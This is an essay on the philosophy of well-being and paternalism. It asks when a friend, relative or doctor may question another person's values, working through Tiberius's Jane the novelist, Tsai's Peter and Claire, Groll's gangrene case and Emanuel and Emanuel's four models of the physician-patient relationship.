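# When a helper may question another person's values

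## What it is to value something and what it is to question a value

Helping someone usually means helping them get what they care about. But a helper, such as a friend, relative, doctor or adviser, sometimes suspects that the thing a person cares about makes that person's life worse, and has to decide whether to say so. Two branches of ethics bear on this decision. The theory of well-being concerns what makes a life go well for the person living it, which may differ from what makes the life admirable or useful to others. The debate about paternalism concerns when, if ever, anyone may interfere with a person's choices or judgment for that person's own good.

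In *Helping Friends*, Valerie Tiberius (2014) describes a friend, Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. She thinks Liam's therapist can probably be blunt about this. His mother, who has never really accepted that he is gay, would help most by saying nothing. The two may well share an opinion of the fiancé and have equally good evidence for it, so being right about what is bad for someone does not settle whether to bring it up.

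### Valuing and wanting

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius says that to value something is to be motivated towards it, to have feelings about it that go along with that motivation, and to judge that it bears on how well one's life is going. In her example, a woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, feels disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how her life is going. A "value" in this sense is whatever a person values, such as a relationship, an activity, a project or an ideal. It belongs to a particular person, although nearly everyone values health, friendship, family and meaningful work.

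Wanting something requires much less than valuing it. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, collects cases in which people badly want something they do not value at all. A diner whose food is getting cold may want the waiter to come back with the ketchup more intensely than she wants any of her long-term goals. A compulsive hand-washer wants to wash again. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain but makes the addict wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The supply never runs out, so the addict satisfies this desire every day, yet seems no better off for it. Raibley uses these cases against the theory that well-being consists in satisfying desires. They also show that the strength of a craving is poor evidence of what a person cares about, so a helper can talk the diner out of the ketchup without questioning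 any of her values.

Values also last longer than most wants, and people plan around them. According to a review of Tiberius's 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that people identify themselves by their values more readily than by their desires. People also generally think they ought to have reasons for what they value, which makes it possible to question a value. It would be odd to ask the diner to justify her craving, but a man who has given twenty years to a political party can usually tell a friend why.

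A person can have one of the three elements without the others. Someone can judge a thing good without valuing it, as when a person thinks the Icelandic sagas are great literature but has no wish to read them. Tiberius, in *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, mentions people who identify as readers of great literature but fall asleep over classic novels. It is more controversial whether someone can value a thing without judging it good. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's four conditions for valuing a thing for its own sake. The person must believe that the thing is good, be prone to various emotions about it, experience those emotions as fitting, and treat considerations about it as reasons for acting. Kubala thinks the first condition is unnecessary. His example is Rafael, who regards professional sport as a waste of time but gets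 caught up in the 2008 European football tournament while he is in Munich. Rafael reads about the players, watches the matches in pubs, is frustrated when Spain score in the final, and thinks his frustration is fitting. He still says, when asked, that following football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala argues that if Rafael keeps watching after the tournament ends, the natural conclusion is that he values football without believing it valuable.

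*Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) presents a harder case. Barak has been a devoted partner to Abby for years and then becomes seriously depressed. He stops making an effort when there is tension between them, hardly reacts to the good and bad things that happen to her, and no longer gives her needs any special weight. He would still sincerely say that he values the partnership. Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts of valuing, which give opposite answers about whether he does. On the surface-account, valuing something just is having the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, to a sufficient degree, and Barak has lost them. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects, so Barak may have the state without them. Jahn and Beck find both answers understandable.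 A friend of the couple can see, without choosing between the accounts, that Barak's coldness is weak evidence about what he will care about once he is well.

Tiberius allows for such cases. Her three elements describe valuing in its most complete form, and she accepts that motives, feelings and judgments sometimes conflict. Complete harmony among them is a goal to work towards. The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes a recent handbook chapter in which Raibley and Tiberius say that prizing things in this unconflicted way is directly good for a person.

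Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, holds that a person does not really value a thing while ignorant of its true nature. If the definition included this condition, a serious mistake about the thing would show that the person never valued it, and a helper would have no value to question. Tiberius's definition has no such condition, and ordinary speech seems to fit her definition better. A man can value his friendship with someone who has been swindling him for years. It is more natural to say that his value rests on a false belief than that he has no value at all, and this looser usage has the advantage of leaving open what the false belief shows.

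### Means, specifications and core values

People's values are connected to one another. People value some things largely as a means to others, as in Tiberius's example of running marathons for the sake of health and fitness. Other values specify a more general one. If someone values playing the piano as a way of valuing music, playing is what valuing music amounts to in that person's life, rather than a means to it. What Tiberius calls core values are more important to the person, more central to their other values, or more likely to matter at least partly for their own sake. She treats this as a matter of degree and notes that core values are often so general that nobody can pursue them without first specifying them. A person who values family, for example, still has to work out whether that means staying at home with the children, earning the money, or a bit of both.

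Whether a person values something only as a means or also for itself affects how much a helper asks by questioning it. Kubala's test for valuing something only as a means is whether the person would give it up without any sense of loss if the same benefits were available another way. If a runner with bad knees values running only as a means, she will take the suggestion of swimming as practical advice. But if she also values it for itself, perhaps because the races have come to matter in their own right after ten years, she will hear a proposal to give up part of her life. The helper may not know which is true of her, and she may not know either.

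Specifications of a value are easier to change than the value itself, because the general value survives the change. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor*, Tiberius describes one person who thinks fulfilling the value of music means playing an instrument at a high level, and another who thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. If the first person can no longer play at that level, she might do well to shift her standard of success towards the second person's. Tiberius says that people are unlikely to change the basic things that matter to them, but that they can change how those things matter. If she is right, a helper with doubts will usually do better to question a specification or a standard of success than the core value behind it.

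### Jane the novelist

Tiberius's example of a specification that has gone wrong is Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has spent her working life writing novels. She has no talent for it, and Tiberius supposes that it will never bring her anything but frustration. The problem is how Jane has specified her core values, which seem sound in themselves, so a person who wanted to help would look for other ways she could be creative and accomplish something. She might take up an art she has more talent for, or come to see the creative side of other work she is good at. It also matters whether Jane could make such a change. Tiberius observes that if she will never give up the dream of being a writer, a long campaign to talk her out of it might do no good.

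In the original case the ground for doubt is that the novels defeat the wish for accomplishment that they were supposed to serve. Tiberius does not describe what Jane believes or how she feels at her desk, and one can fill in the story in several ways, each of which gives a friend a different reason to wonder about the writing:

- **False belief:** Jane thinks that editors reject her books because serious fiction does not sell, when in fact they find the prose poor.
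- **Conflict with other values:** the novels take the time and money that she needs for her children and her health, both of which she also values.
- **Instability:** she renounces writing every spring and takes it up again every autumn.
- **Weak emotional support:** she judges that writing is the most important thing she does, yet she dreads sitting down to it and feels nothing when she finishes a chapter.

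Philosophers disagree about whether any of these is enough to show that a value is mistaken, and about whether it would entitle a friend to speak. The example is also simpler than real life because it stipulates that Jane has no talent. A real friend would have only an opinion about that, perhaps based on two manuscripts and influenced by a dislike of historical fiction.

### From asking to overriding

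A friend who has come to doubt Jane's devotion to writing novels need not act on the doubt. He may privately think that her life is going badly and go on reading her drafts. Tiberius lists the ways of acting on such a doubt as giving advice, providing alternatives, withdrawing support, intervening directly, coercing and using force. Asking, informing and giving reasons are gentler than any of these. The friend can ask Jane whether writing still gives her what she hoped for, tell her what an editor said to him about her last book, or argue that she would get more of what she wants from teaching or pottery. He can also advise her to stop. If he has been paying part of her rent so that she can write, he can stop paying. At the far end, he can cancel her place at a writers' retreat without telling her, or delete the manuscript.

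When the friend asks, informs or gives reasons, he is *questioning* Jane's value, because he invites her to reconsider it and leaves the decision to her. Ordinary advice that comes with reasons also counts as questioning. When he deletes the manuscript, he is *overriding* the value, which means acting against it without her agreement. Withdrawing the rent money fits neither description well. Jane still decides, but he has changed the consequences of her decision, and whether this counts as pressure probably depends on whether he was free to stop paying anyway.

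Tiberius gives four conditions under which it can make sense to discount, ignore or override someone's values. They concern harm, the person's capacity to change, the relationship, and what the helper is in a position to know. She adds that the conditions become more stringent as the helper's action becomes more intrusive. Even to question a value, a helper needs some grounds for doubt, though presumably much weaker grounds than he would need for deleting a manuscript. The *threshold* for questioning is how strong those grounds for doubt must be. This report is about these milder cases, in which the helper raises a question and leaves the decision to the person.

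Even the milder ways of questioning a value can have strong effects. "Are you still writing?" can be a friendly question from one person and a judgment from another. Repetition also matters, since a friend who only asks about Jane's prospects, but does so every week, may weigh on her more than one who once declines to lend her money. Tiberius remarks that people are unlikely to confide in a friend who criticises their choices too much, or to turn to that friend when things go badly. Such a critic may therefore lose the chance to help later.

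### Subjective and objective theories of well-being

Whether a value can be mistaken depends partly on what well-being is. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* defines subjective theories as those on which something is good for a person only if the person has a favourable attitude towards it, or would under ideal conditions such as full information. Objective theories deny this, so an objective theorist may say that knowledge, friendship or achievement is good even for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Suppose that Jane loved her days at the desk and did not mind that the books were bad. Many subjective theorists would struggle to say what was wrong with her life, while an objective theorist who counts achievement as a good could say that it lacked something.

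Tiberius thinks two kinds of theory of well-being are awkward for a would-be helper. If well-being is getting what one wants or enjoys, it is hard to explain how a person could want the wrong things. If it consists of goods unconnected to the person's desires, the helper's advice is likely to seem condescending. Her own *value fulfillment theory*, which tries to avoid both problems, says that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils suitable values over time. On this theory, which values are suitable depends on the person's own psychology.

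A helper can't work out when to speak from any of these theories alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could consistently hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference. A friend who is certain that Jane is wasting her life may therefore think it is none of his business, while a convinced subjectivist may regularly ask her about it.

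## The view that giving reasons never needs special permission

One simple view is that a helper may always question another person's values. On this view, anyone who sincerely wants Jane's life to go better may question her devotion to writing, because the decision stays with her. The helper needs no invitation and no particular strength of evidence, and goes wrong only by using pressure, deceit or force.

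### Mill on persuasion and compulsion

The classic source for this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that society may exercise power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others, and he counts both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion as power. The person's own good never justifies compulsion, but it is a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him". In the fourth chapter, Mill says that others may even press unwanted advice on a person, provided that he remains the final judge. He thinks politeness makes people too reluctant to do this. He considers it a service to warn a man whose conduct leads others to regard him as a fool, and he wishes that people could point out one another's faults without seeming rude or presumptuous.

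One of Mill's main arguments against compulsion does not apply to advice. He thinks the public will probably interfere wrongly in purely personal conduct, because it goes by its own preferences and knows little about what suits the person. Compulsion forces the person to live with that mistake, but they can reject bad advice. A friend who wrongly believes that Jane has no talent does much less damage by telling her so than by deleting her manuscript.

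Mill's distinction also applies to the friend who pays part of Jane's rent. Mill allows people to avoid someone whose way of living they dislike, and to favour others in optional kindnesses, but not to inflict a loss as a punishment. So the friend could presumably choose to spend the money on someone else, but he could not stop paying in order to make Jane uncomfortable until she gave up writing.

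Mill is setting limits on coercive power, and an act can stay within those limits and still be wrong for some other reason. Mocking a nervous friend's piano playing, for example, compels nobody but is unkind. Showing that a sincere helper may always give reasons therefore requires a further argument that giving reasons is respectful in itself.

### Why giving reasons seems respectful

Cholbi (2016) makes such an argument in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*. He thinks paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes his own judgment for the other person's about what to pursue or how to pursue it. A helper who sincerely tries to persuade someone with reasons shows at least minimal confidence in that person's judgment and gives them a chance to use it. Cholbi contrasts this with a bribe. If a friend paid Jane to stop writing, she would still be choosing, but the money would have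 nothing to do with whether writing is worth her time. If he argued with her about it instead, she would have to assess the considerations her choice ought to depend on.

Staying silent can be less respectful than giving reasons. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) discusses Seana Shiffrin's example of a woman who will not help a man with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies too much on other people. She is being paternalistic if she simply refuses for this reason, but not if she tells him the reason and persuades him to do the work alone. Galley concludes that people have a prima facie obligation (one that other considerations can outweigh) not to hold back from persuading someone merely because they doubt that the person can respond to reasons.

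Galley mainly discusses moral and political disagreements, but one of his examples is about a man's own good. Tim is an alcoholic whose family organises an intervention. They evidently doubt his will, but they trust that once they have spoken, he will recognise that drinking is harming him. If they said nothing because they thought he could never see it, they would have given up on his judgment as well. Similarly, a friend who keeps quiet because he thinks Jane could not take in the truth is not obviously treating her better than one who tells her. Galley accepts silence for reasons unrelated to distrust, such as tiredness or lack of time, so a helper need not voice every doubt. Many people also keep quiet because they think the matter is none of their business, which is not insulting either.

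### Peter and Claire

George Tsai's "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014) disputes the assumption that giving reasons is always respectful, arguing that a helper can treat someone paternalistically while offering her only good reasons. In his main example, which Galley quotes at length, Claire, an adult, has offers from a few law schools and philosophy PhD programmes. Her father Peter thinks she is not capable of considering everything she should, and worries that she will choose wrongly. He strongly prefers law and is not open to hearing that he is mistaken. That same evening, although she has another month to decide, he presents her with income statistics, placement data, the outlook for jobs and testimonials about the climate for women in each profession, and makes clear that he wants her to choose law.

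Tsai's objection begins with Peter's motive, which is that he does not trust Claire to gather and weigh the evidence herself. This is different from disagreeing with her, since a father might think philosophy a poor choice and still trust how his daughter was making the decision.

Claire can also tell that her father distrusts her. She has a month to look up what lawyers earn, and he has not waited to see whether she will. If he had given her the same figures three weeks later, after she asked what he thought, she would have had much less reason to feel insulted.

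Finally, Peter intrudes on a decision that Claire was entitled to think through alone, which makes it less fully hers even if she picks philosophy. Tsai distinguishes the rational pressure of reasons from the pressure that a person exerts by giving them. Lawyers' higher pay is relevant to Claire's choice whoever mentions it. But once her father has made a case for law, she may also think about how to answer him and whether she will disappoint him. Tsai says, in a passage that McKenna (2025) quotes in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, that this can keep her from engaging more directly with the reasons most relevant to her choice, and can leave her with a sense of loss.

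Tsai holds that the distrust, its communication and the intrusion are together enough to make persuasion paternalistic, even if Peter's figures are right and Claire would be rational to act on them. This matters because the simple answer assumed that a person who receives only good reasons has nothing to complain about.

A helper can also speak too late. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) build on Tsai's remarks about timing. They describe Bertha, who is unexpectedly pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion. Her acquaintance Alice has good arguments for one option, but Bertha has not asked for them. If Alice offers them immediately, she interferes with Bertha's choice of when to think about the matter and with the decision itself. If Alice waits until Bertha has firmly decided and made an appointment, Mitchell and Douglas think she is even more disrespectful,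 because she implies that Bertha has decided badly. She may also leave Bertha doubting her ability to make such decisions. They add that it might be appropriate for a very close friend to offer the same arguments. Tsai has written separately about paternalism in intimate relationships.

Timing is harder to judge when the subject is a value, because people often have no deadline for deciding. Jane committed herself to novels decades ago but could still stop tomorrow, so by the standard for Bertha, any friend who questions her writing now is both far too late and early enough.

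McKenna extends Tsai's point to medicine. Craig has a chronic condition, and his doctor spends a long time explaining why he should use a particular assistive device. The doctor does not have the condition himself and can say little about the cost or inconvenience of the device, or how it would fit into Craig's life. The doctor also controls which treatments Craig can get. McKenna thinks the doctor disrespects Craig's autonomy by pressing these arguments on him, even if they are good. The example would be more convincing if the doctor's explanation were less one-sided. Part of the problem is that Craig hears mostly about the benefits, and a doctor who was equally thorough about the drawbacks would probably put much less pressure on him.

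### Replies to Tsai

Few of the replies defend Peter. Cholbi accepts that people can offer reasons while showing mistrust through their timing and tone, for example by flooding someone with information while subtly hurrying the decision. The disagreement is mostly about what Peter did wrong and how much other persuasion is open to the same criticism.

Ryan Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that persuasion can be objectionably paternalistic, but disagrees about why it is wrong. Davis thinks it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will, while he takes Tsai to hold that it is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life. These explanations can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose Claire likes to hear her father's opinion early because she thinks best when she has someone to argue with. On Davis's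 account, Peter would seem to do her no wrong by giving it, even if her decision ends up less independent than it might have been. If she has instead asked him to leave her alone until the end of the month, he seems to wrong her even by bringing a single useful article.

Davis's account is easier for a helper to apply. Peter can ask Claire whether she wants to hear from him, but he can hardly find out how his advice would affect the value of her life. The drawback is that the account gives great weight to a person's wish not to listen, and people are sometimes most reluctant to hear the advice that would help them most.

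Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. Roughly, this means that the persuader interferes in another person's inquiry for the sake of what that person will know or understand. Claire's complaint would then be that Peter has meddled in how she investigates her options. This fits what Peter does, since he only gives her evidence, but it fits his aims less well. He wants her to become a lawyer, and would probably be content if she did so without understanding the job market any better. Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If he is right, the case shows that people can persuade badly, but leaves open whether someone who persuaded well could be at fault.

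Galley makes a similar reply in more detail. He thinks persuasion doesn't require Peter's faults. Some distrust is unavoidable, because nobody who completely trusted another person to get the answer right would try to persuade them. But Peter could have thought only that Claire had missed a particular statistic. He could have presented it tentatively and acknowledged that the choice was hers. He could also have let her try to change his mind, and by refusing he fails to treat her as an equal. Galley argues that a helper who behaved this way might still meet all of Tsai's conditions to some degree without doing anything objectionable.

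Galley seems right that the example combines several faults. To isolate the timing, suppose that Peter is modest and open-minded and brings only one article, but does so on the evening the offers arrive, when Claire wanted a few days to herself. She might reasonably be annoyed. It would not help for him to say that he was happy to hear her side, since she did not want a discussion yet. Bad timing therefore seems to be a fault in its own right, though a small one in this version.

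### Whether a helper should ask before arguing

If persuasion is wrong when it goes against a person's will, the obvious remedy is to ask first. Cholbi agrees that consent removes the charge of paternalism, because the person has then used their own judgment to authorise what the helper does. In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey consider whether people should routinely ask first.

Stevens and Casey's case for asking starts from the fact that people cannot simply choose what to believe. Once Jane has understood an argument against writing novels, she cannot directly control whether it convinces her, but she can control what she listens to. Stevens and Casey mention a person who refuses to hear evidence of a partner's unfaithfulness because oppressive laws make it impossible to leave. Presenting an argument without warning deprives people of this control.

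Stevens and Casey nevertheless reject a general rule that people need consent before giving reasons. A friend who asks Jane whether he may give her an argument against writing novels has already told her that he has one, which may itself affect what she believes, so he would need her consent even to ask for it. Stories, opinions and displays of emotion also influence beliefs, so applying the rule consistently would end nearly all conversation. Stevens and Casey also point out that someone who argues openly presents a claim as a reason, so the listener knows that she can check whether it is a good one. A story may change her mind without this warning. It seems to follow that bluntness is sometimes more respectful. If Jane's friend keeps telling her anecdotes about happy former novelists, he may influence her more than if he said he thought she should stop writing novels, and she is less likely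 to notice.

Stevens and Casey think that some arguments require consent, partly because the listener may be in no state to assess what she hears. They imagine an argument about whether someone's ageing mother should move into a retirement home. It may be harmless over a relaxed dinner, but not right after the mother has gone into hospital, when anxious relatives are around.

Another reason is that some arguments are what they call momentous. These directly concern a person's identity, worldview or central projects, and could change them profoundly. An argument about God's existence may be mundane for a comfortable agnostic but momentous for a believer struggling with unwanted doubts. Arguments about how to achieve a goal someone already has are usually mundane. By this standard, a friend should normally ask Jane before he questions whether creativity deserves such a large place in her life,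 but he probably doesn't need to ask before suggesting that she try short stories.

Jane knows better than her friend does which subjects are momentous for her. Stevens and Casey conclude that if she says she does not want to hear an argument, he should normally keep it to himself, even if he did not need to ask beforehand. They allow exceptions when there are strong moral reasons for her to hear it. They still disagree with Mill, who lets people press their advice on someone who does not want it. Stevens and Casey have the better case when Jane has already heard the argument, because she knows what she is refusing. Mill's position is more plausible for a first warning about something she does not know, since she cannot tell whether she wants the information until she has some idea of what it is.

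### How much justification questioning needs

A helper who lacks permission may still have a sufficient justification. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, distinguishes considerations that remove the disrespect in an act of persuasion from those that merely outweigh it. Fully informed consent plausibly removes the disrespect, while a large benefit only outweighs it, and the persuader may afterwards owe the other person an apology. Suppose Jane's friend has promised, at her request, never to mention her writing again, and he then learns that the publisher who wants her savings is a fraud. He should tell her, and he could also reasonably apologize for breaking his promise.

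Mill and Cholbi disagree about how much questioning a person differs from overriding him. Mill thinks the two differ in kind, because a person's own good can justify persuading him but never compelling him. Julian Savulescu has defended the same distinction for doctors and their patients. Cholbi thinks that paternalism is presumptively wrong but that a large enough benefit can justify it. The more the helper interferes with the person's will, the larger the benefit must be. Refusing birthday presents to encourage a friend's thrift, for example, interferes less than disabling the pop-up advertisements on the friend's computer.

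Cholbi also considers it worse, other things being equal, to interfere with a person's choice of ends than with her pursuit of ends she has already chosen, because the choice of ends is more central to who she is. His examples involve deception, as when a mother exaggerates the dangers of alcohol to her adult child. But if the same is true of honest persuasion, Jane's friend needs better grounds to question her devotion to writing than to question her choice of agent.

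Questioning a person's values does need a justification, then, but usually a slight one. A helper who wrongly overrides a value may cause the person to lose something she cannot get back, while one who wrongly questions it will usually take some of her time and peace of mind, and may lose some of her trust. A friend who has read two of Jane's manuscripts and found them weak has enough reason to ask her, at a quiet moment, whether writing still gives her what she hoped for. He would need to know much more before telling her, unasked, that she ought to stop, and he would not be entitled to delete a manuscript however many weak ones he had read.

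## Whether a helper may judge a person's ends: the case against and the case for

A friend needs little justification for asking Jane whether her novels still give her what she hoped for. But suppose they do, and he just thinks that writing bad novels is a poor use of forty years. He then accepts her facts and methods but doubts her end, which is what she is aiming at. Some people think a helper has no right to act on such a doubt. Others think a helper who keeps to facts and methods leaves out the most important part of helping. Medical ethicists have worked out both positions in the most detail, since doctors often advise patients who want something that seems bad for them.

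### Disagreements about means and about ends

Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, uses one case to sort disagreements between doctors and patients. Horace Johnson, who is forty and has diabetes, has gangrene in his smallest toe. His physician, Dr Garcia, thinks he could die unless a surgeon removes the toe, but Johnson refuses. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but not mentally ill, so nobody may amputate against his will. What Garcia can usefully say to him depends on why he is refusing.

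He may believe that amputation does not work and that he will recover without it. He and Garcia then both want him to be rid of the gangrene and disagree only about the means. Medical evidence can settle that disagreement, and Garcia can cite studies and explain why the operation works. Her case is nearly as strong if he wants to treat himself with a diet of raw vegetables. Nobody has tested that diet in a trial, but what doctors know about the body and about vegetables is enough to show that it would fail.

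The patient may instead expect God to cure him, which Groll says could mean two things. If he thinks God generally cures people with his kind of gangrene, then such people should generally recover without surgery, and Garcia can check whether they do. If he thinks only that God will cure him in particular, he and Garcia still disagree about means, but evidence about other patients will not change his mind, and waiting to see whether he dies would not help either of them.

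Finally, he may accept everything Garcia says about gangrene and still prefer dying with ten toes to living with nine. This is a disagreement about ends. Groll points out that no study could show that a long life without the toe is better than a short one with it. People can use research to find out how to get what matters to them, but it cannot directly show what should matter.

People can easily mistake a disagreement about ends for one about means. Groll mentions a patient who wants a surgeon to remove her healthy leg because she feels she is a legless person in a body with legs. She and her doctor both say they want her to be healthy, but they have different ideas of what health is, so Groll counts this as a disagreement about ends. By the same reasoning, Jane and her friend may disagree about ends when they discuss whether writing novels is a good way for her to be creative, because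 they may have different ideas of a creative life. A rule against questioning ends would then exclude much ordinary advice. Her friend could tell her what an editor said about her prose, but he could not argue that teaching well is just as creative.

### Reasons for leaving ends alone

Groll argues against Robert Veatch, a medical ethicist who thinks that doctors hardly ever know what is best for their patients. Veatch argues that a doctor who aims only at a patient's medical good will often advise badly, because rational people are willing to give up some health for other things. But a doctor who aims at the patient's good as a whole has to judge spiritual, financial and aesthetic matters, which medical training doesn't prepare doctors to do. Even within medicine, relieving pain may shorten a life, and a doctor has no special skill in deciding how a particular patient should weigh pain relief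 against a longer life. Veatch concludes that doctors should help patients pursue their interests as the patients themselves understand them.

Another argument against judging a person's ends is that people have the final say over what their own lives are for. Groll quotes the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who writes that how to live with serious illness involves "value decisions no one can make for us". Groll accepts that competent patients have the right to decide. But this right only settles who decides about Mr Johnson's toe. His choice could still be terrible, and Garcia could tell him so while respecting his right to make it.

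To show that the helper should keep quiet, one would need a stronger claim. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, examines a view he calls the agent-constitution of the good. On this view, the desires and goals of autonomous people, meaning those who govern their own lives, determine what is best for them. If a diabetic woman autonomously chose not to take insulin, taking it would then not be in her interest, and a helper who thought otherwise would be wrong. Kious, a psychiatrist, argues that the view is false, and that people can be mistaken about their own good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He thinks the view seems true because, when a decision is private and affects nobody else, people usually fail to notice the other constraints on a person's good.

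The view would also make it hard to say what it means to help someone. According to *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment*, if doctors measure benefit only by the patient's own values, the duty to benefit patients becomes nothing more than the duty to respect their autonomy. Likewise, a friend who wanted Jane's life to go well could only want her to get whatever she had chosen. If she asked him whether she had chosen well, he could only offer her more information.

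Groll replies to Veatch that someone can lack special expertise on a question and still know the answer. Garcia did not learn in medical school that a long life is worth more than a small toe, but she knows it as any sensible person does. Groll thinks she may discuss it with Mr Johnson, provided she makes clear when she is speaking as a medical authority and when as someone responsible for his welfare. She might also ask a relative or a priest to talk to him. She has to be careful because patients will probably take any advice from a doctor as medical advice. Friends can have this problem too. If Jane's friend is an editor, she has good reason to defer to him about her prose, and she may still defer to him when he tells her that no art is worth so much sacrifice.

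Groll's reply works well for the toe case because hardly anyone shares Mr Johnson's priorities, but it is less useful when sensible people disagree. Many thoughtful people would admire Jane for writing all her life without success, and many others would pity her, so a friend who pities her cannot claim that his view is something any sensible person knows. Veatch seems right that helpers are often ignorant about such things. That is a reason for the friend to be tentative, but he can still tell Jane what he thinks.

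### Savulescu and Madder on arguing with patients

In 1995 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a more active role for doctors, which he called "rational non-interventional paternalism". He thinks doctors should form a view of what is best for a patient, all things considered, and argue for it, but not impose it, even on a patient who then chooses badly. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, quotes his remark that a doctor should be more than a "fact-provider" and should also provide arguments.

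Savulescu thinks that practising medicine already involves value judgments, so doctors who claim to supply only facts are mistaken about their own work. He adds that patients sometimes misjudge what is valuable, and that choices based on these mistakes may fail to express their autonomy. A doctor who only gives the facts does not address such mistakes. In a later reply to Veatch, Savulescu accepts that much depends on whether anything is good for people regardless of what they want. If nothing is, he finds it plausible that patients should look for doctors who share their values, as Veatch recommends. If some things are, doctors and patients need to reason together about the patient's values as well as the medical facts.

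A helper who judges a person's ends need not favor conventional ones. In *Autonomy, the good life and controversial choices* (2007), Savulescu points out that health is only one part of well-being and people can have good reasons to risk it. High-altitude mountaineering, for example, is extremely dangerous but may let a climber achieve great things. He thinks others should encourage unusual choices that are rational and help people who make irrational ones to choose better. A doctor who followed this advice might defend a climber's decision to the climber's worried family.

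Madder, in *Existential autonomy* (1997), objected to Savulescu's model from an anaesthetist's perspective. Madder argues that patients must make their own decisions to be fully autonomous, and that the model undermines the importance of their choosing. In Madder's view, doctors should say which course is medically best, but otherwise they should help patients choose rather than choose for them.

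Savulescu could reply that his doctor does not choose for the patient either. Madder's objection is stronger as a warning about what may happen when a doctor argues with a frightened patient. Fleisje drew on about 200 recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital, in ten of which the patient was reluctant to accept the doctor's suggestion. One of these patients, who was about to have an operation for kidney stones, wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded both the needle used for a spinal block and being awake during surgery. The doctor asked about his fears and gave several reasons for preferring the spinal block, but he did not change his mind. She then told him that a general anaesthetic would involve enough medication to stop his breathing, which she described as scary in itself. In the end he hesitantly agreed to the spinal block.

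Fleisje calls this persuading, in a narrower sense than most writers use, because the patient gave in without changing his mind. When a doctor's reasons change what the patient wants, Fleisje calls it convincing. Another patient, who had bowel cancer, was choosing between two equally effective drug treatments. She at first rejected one because an earlier doctor had told her it could cause incapacitating numbness. When her new doctor explained how to avoid the numbness, she decided that treatment was the better option. The explanation seems to have convinced her, but she also said the doctor was the one with the competence and experience, so she may partly have been deferring.

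These conversations show that a patient's agreement is poor evidence that the doctor's reasons were persuasive, but there are too few of them to show how often argument turns into pressure. If Savulescu's doctor wants to argue without imposing, it would help to ask patients who have just agreed whether they would still prefer the other option, and to be willing to provide it if they say yes.

### Four models of the doctor and patient

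*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) compares four ideal types of this relationship. The types differ in what the doctor assumes about the patient's values and in what patient autonomy means.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's task | The patient's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Promote the patient's well-being, whatever the patient currently prefers | Assent to the doctor's judgment, at the time or later |
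| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Supply the facts and carry out the patient's choice | Control over medical care |
| Interpretive | Unclear and conflicting | Help the patient to work out what they want | Self-understanding |
| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Argue for the most admirable health-related values | Moral self-development |

A helper who corrects only facts and means follows the informative model. Savulescu's doctor fits the deliberative model, while Madder's seems to fall between the informative and the interpretive. Value fulfillment theory takes a middle course, in which a helper judges a person's values by that person's own standards. This is closest to the interpretive model.

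Emanuel and Emanuel illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer that has not spread, and who has recently divorced and gone back to work to support herself. Removing the lump and giving radiation is as effective as removing the breast, but the evidence for adding chemotherapy is mixed. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years, and has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. The informative doctor gives her the survival and recurrence figures, tells her which trials she could join and offers further information.

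The interpretive doctor talks with the patient about what she wants, and suggests that she wants to fight the cancer while keeping a healthy self-image and some good time outside hospital. This points to radiation without chemotherapy, and the doctor asks whether that is right. The deliberative doctor also recommends radiation, but thinks she should enter a trial of chemotherapy, where she would get excellent care and help women who have the disease in future.

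The deliberative doctor is the only one of the four who urges her to adopt a value she may not have held. That value is also a strange choice if the aim is to help her. Taking part in research to help future patients may be admirable, but that does not make it good for a woman trying to rebuild her own life. Emanuel and Emanuel want doctors to recommend the most worthy values, which may not be the ones that would make the patient's life go best for her. A helper who questions someone's values for that person's own sake should distinguish between the two.

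Emanuel and Emanuel nevertheless think the deliberative model is the best general ideal. They accept the paternalistic model only in situations such as emergencies, when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. They reject the informative model mainly because people are often unsure what they want, and can step back from their desires and revise them. The interpretive model accounts for this uncertainty, but it does not allow a doctor to tell a smoker that he ought to care more about his health. They also worry that busy doctors may impose their own values while claiming to express the patient's.

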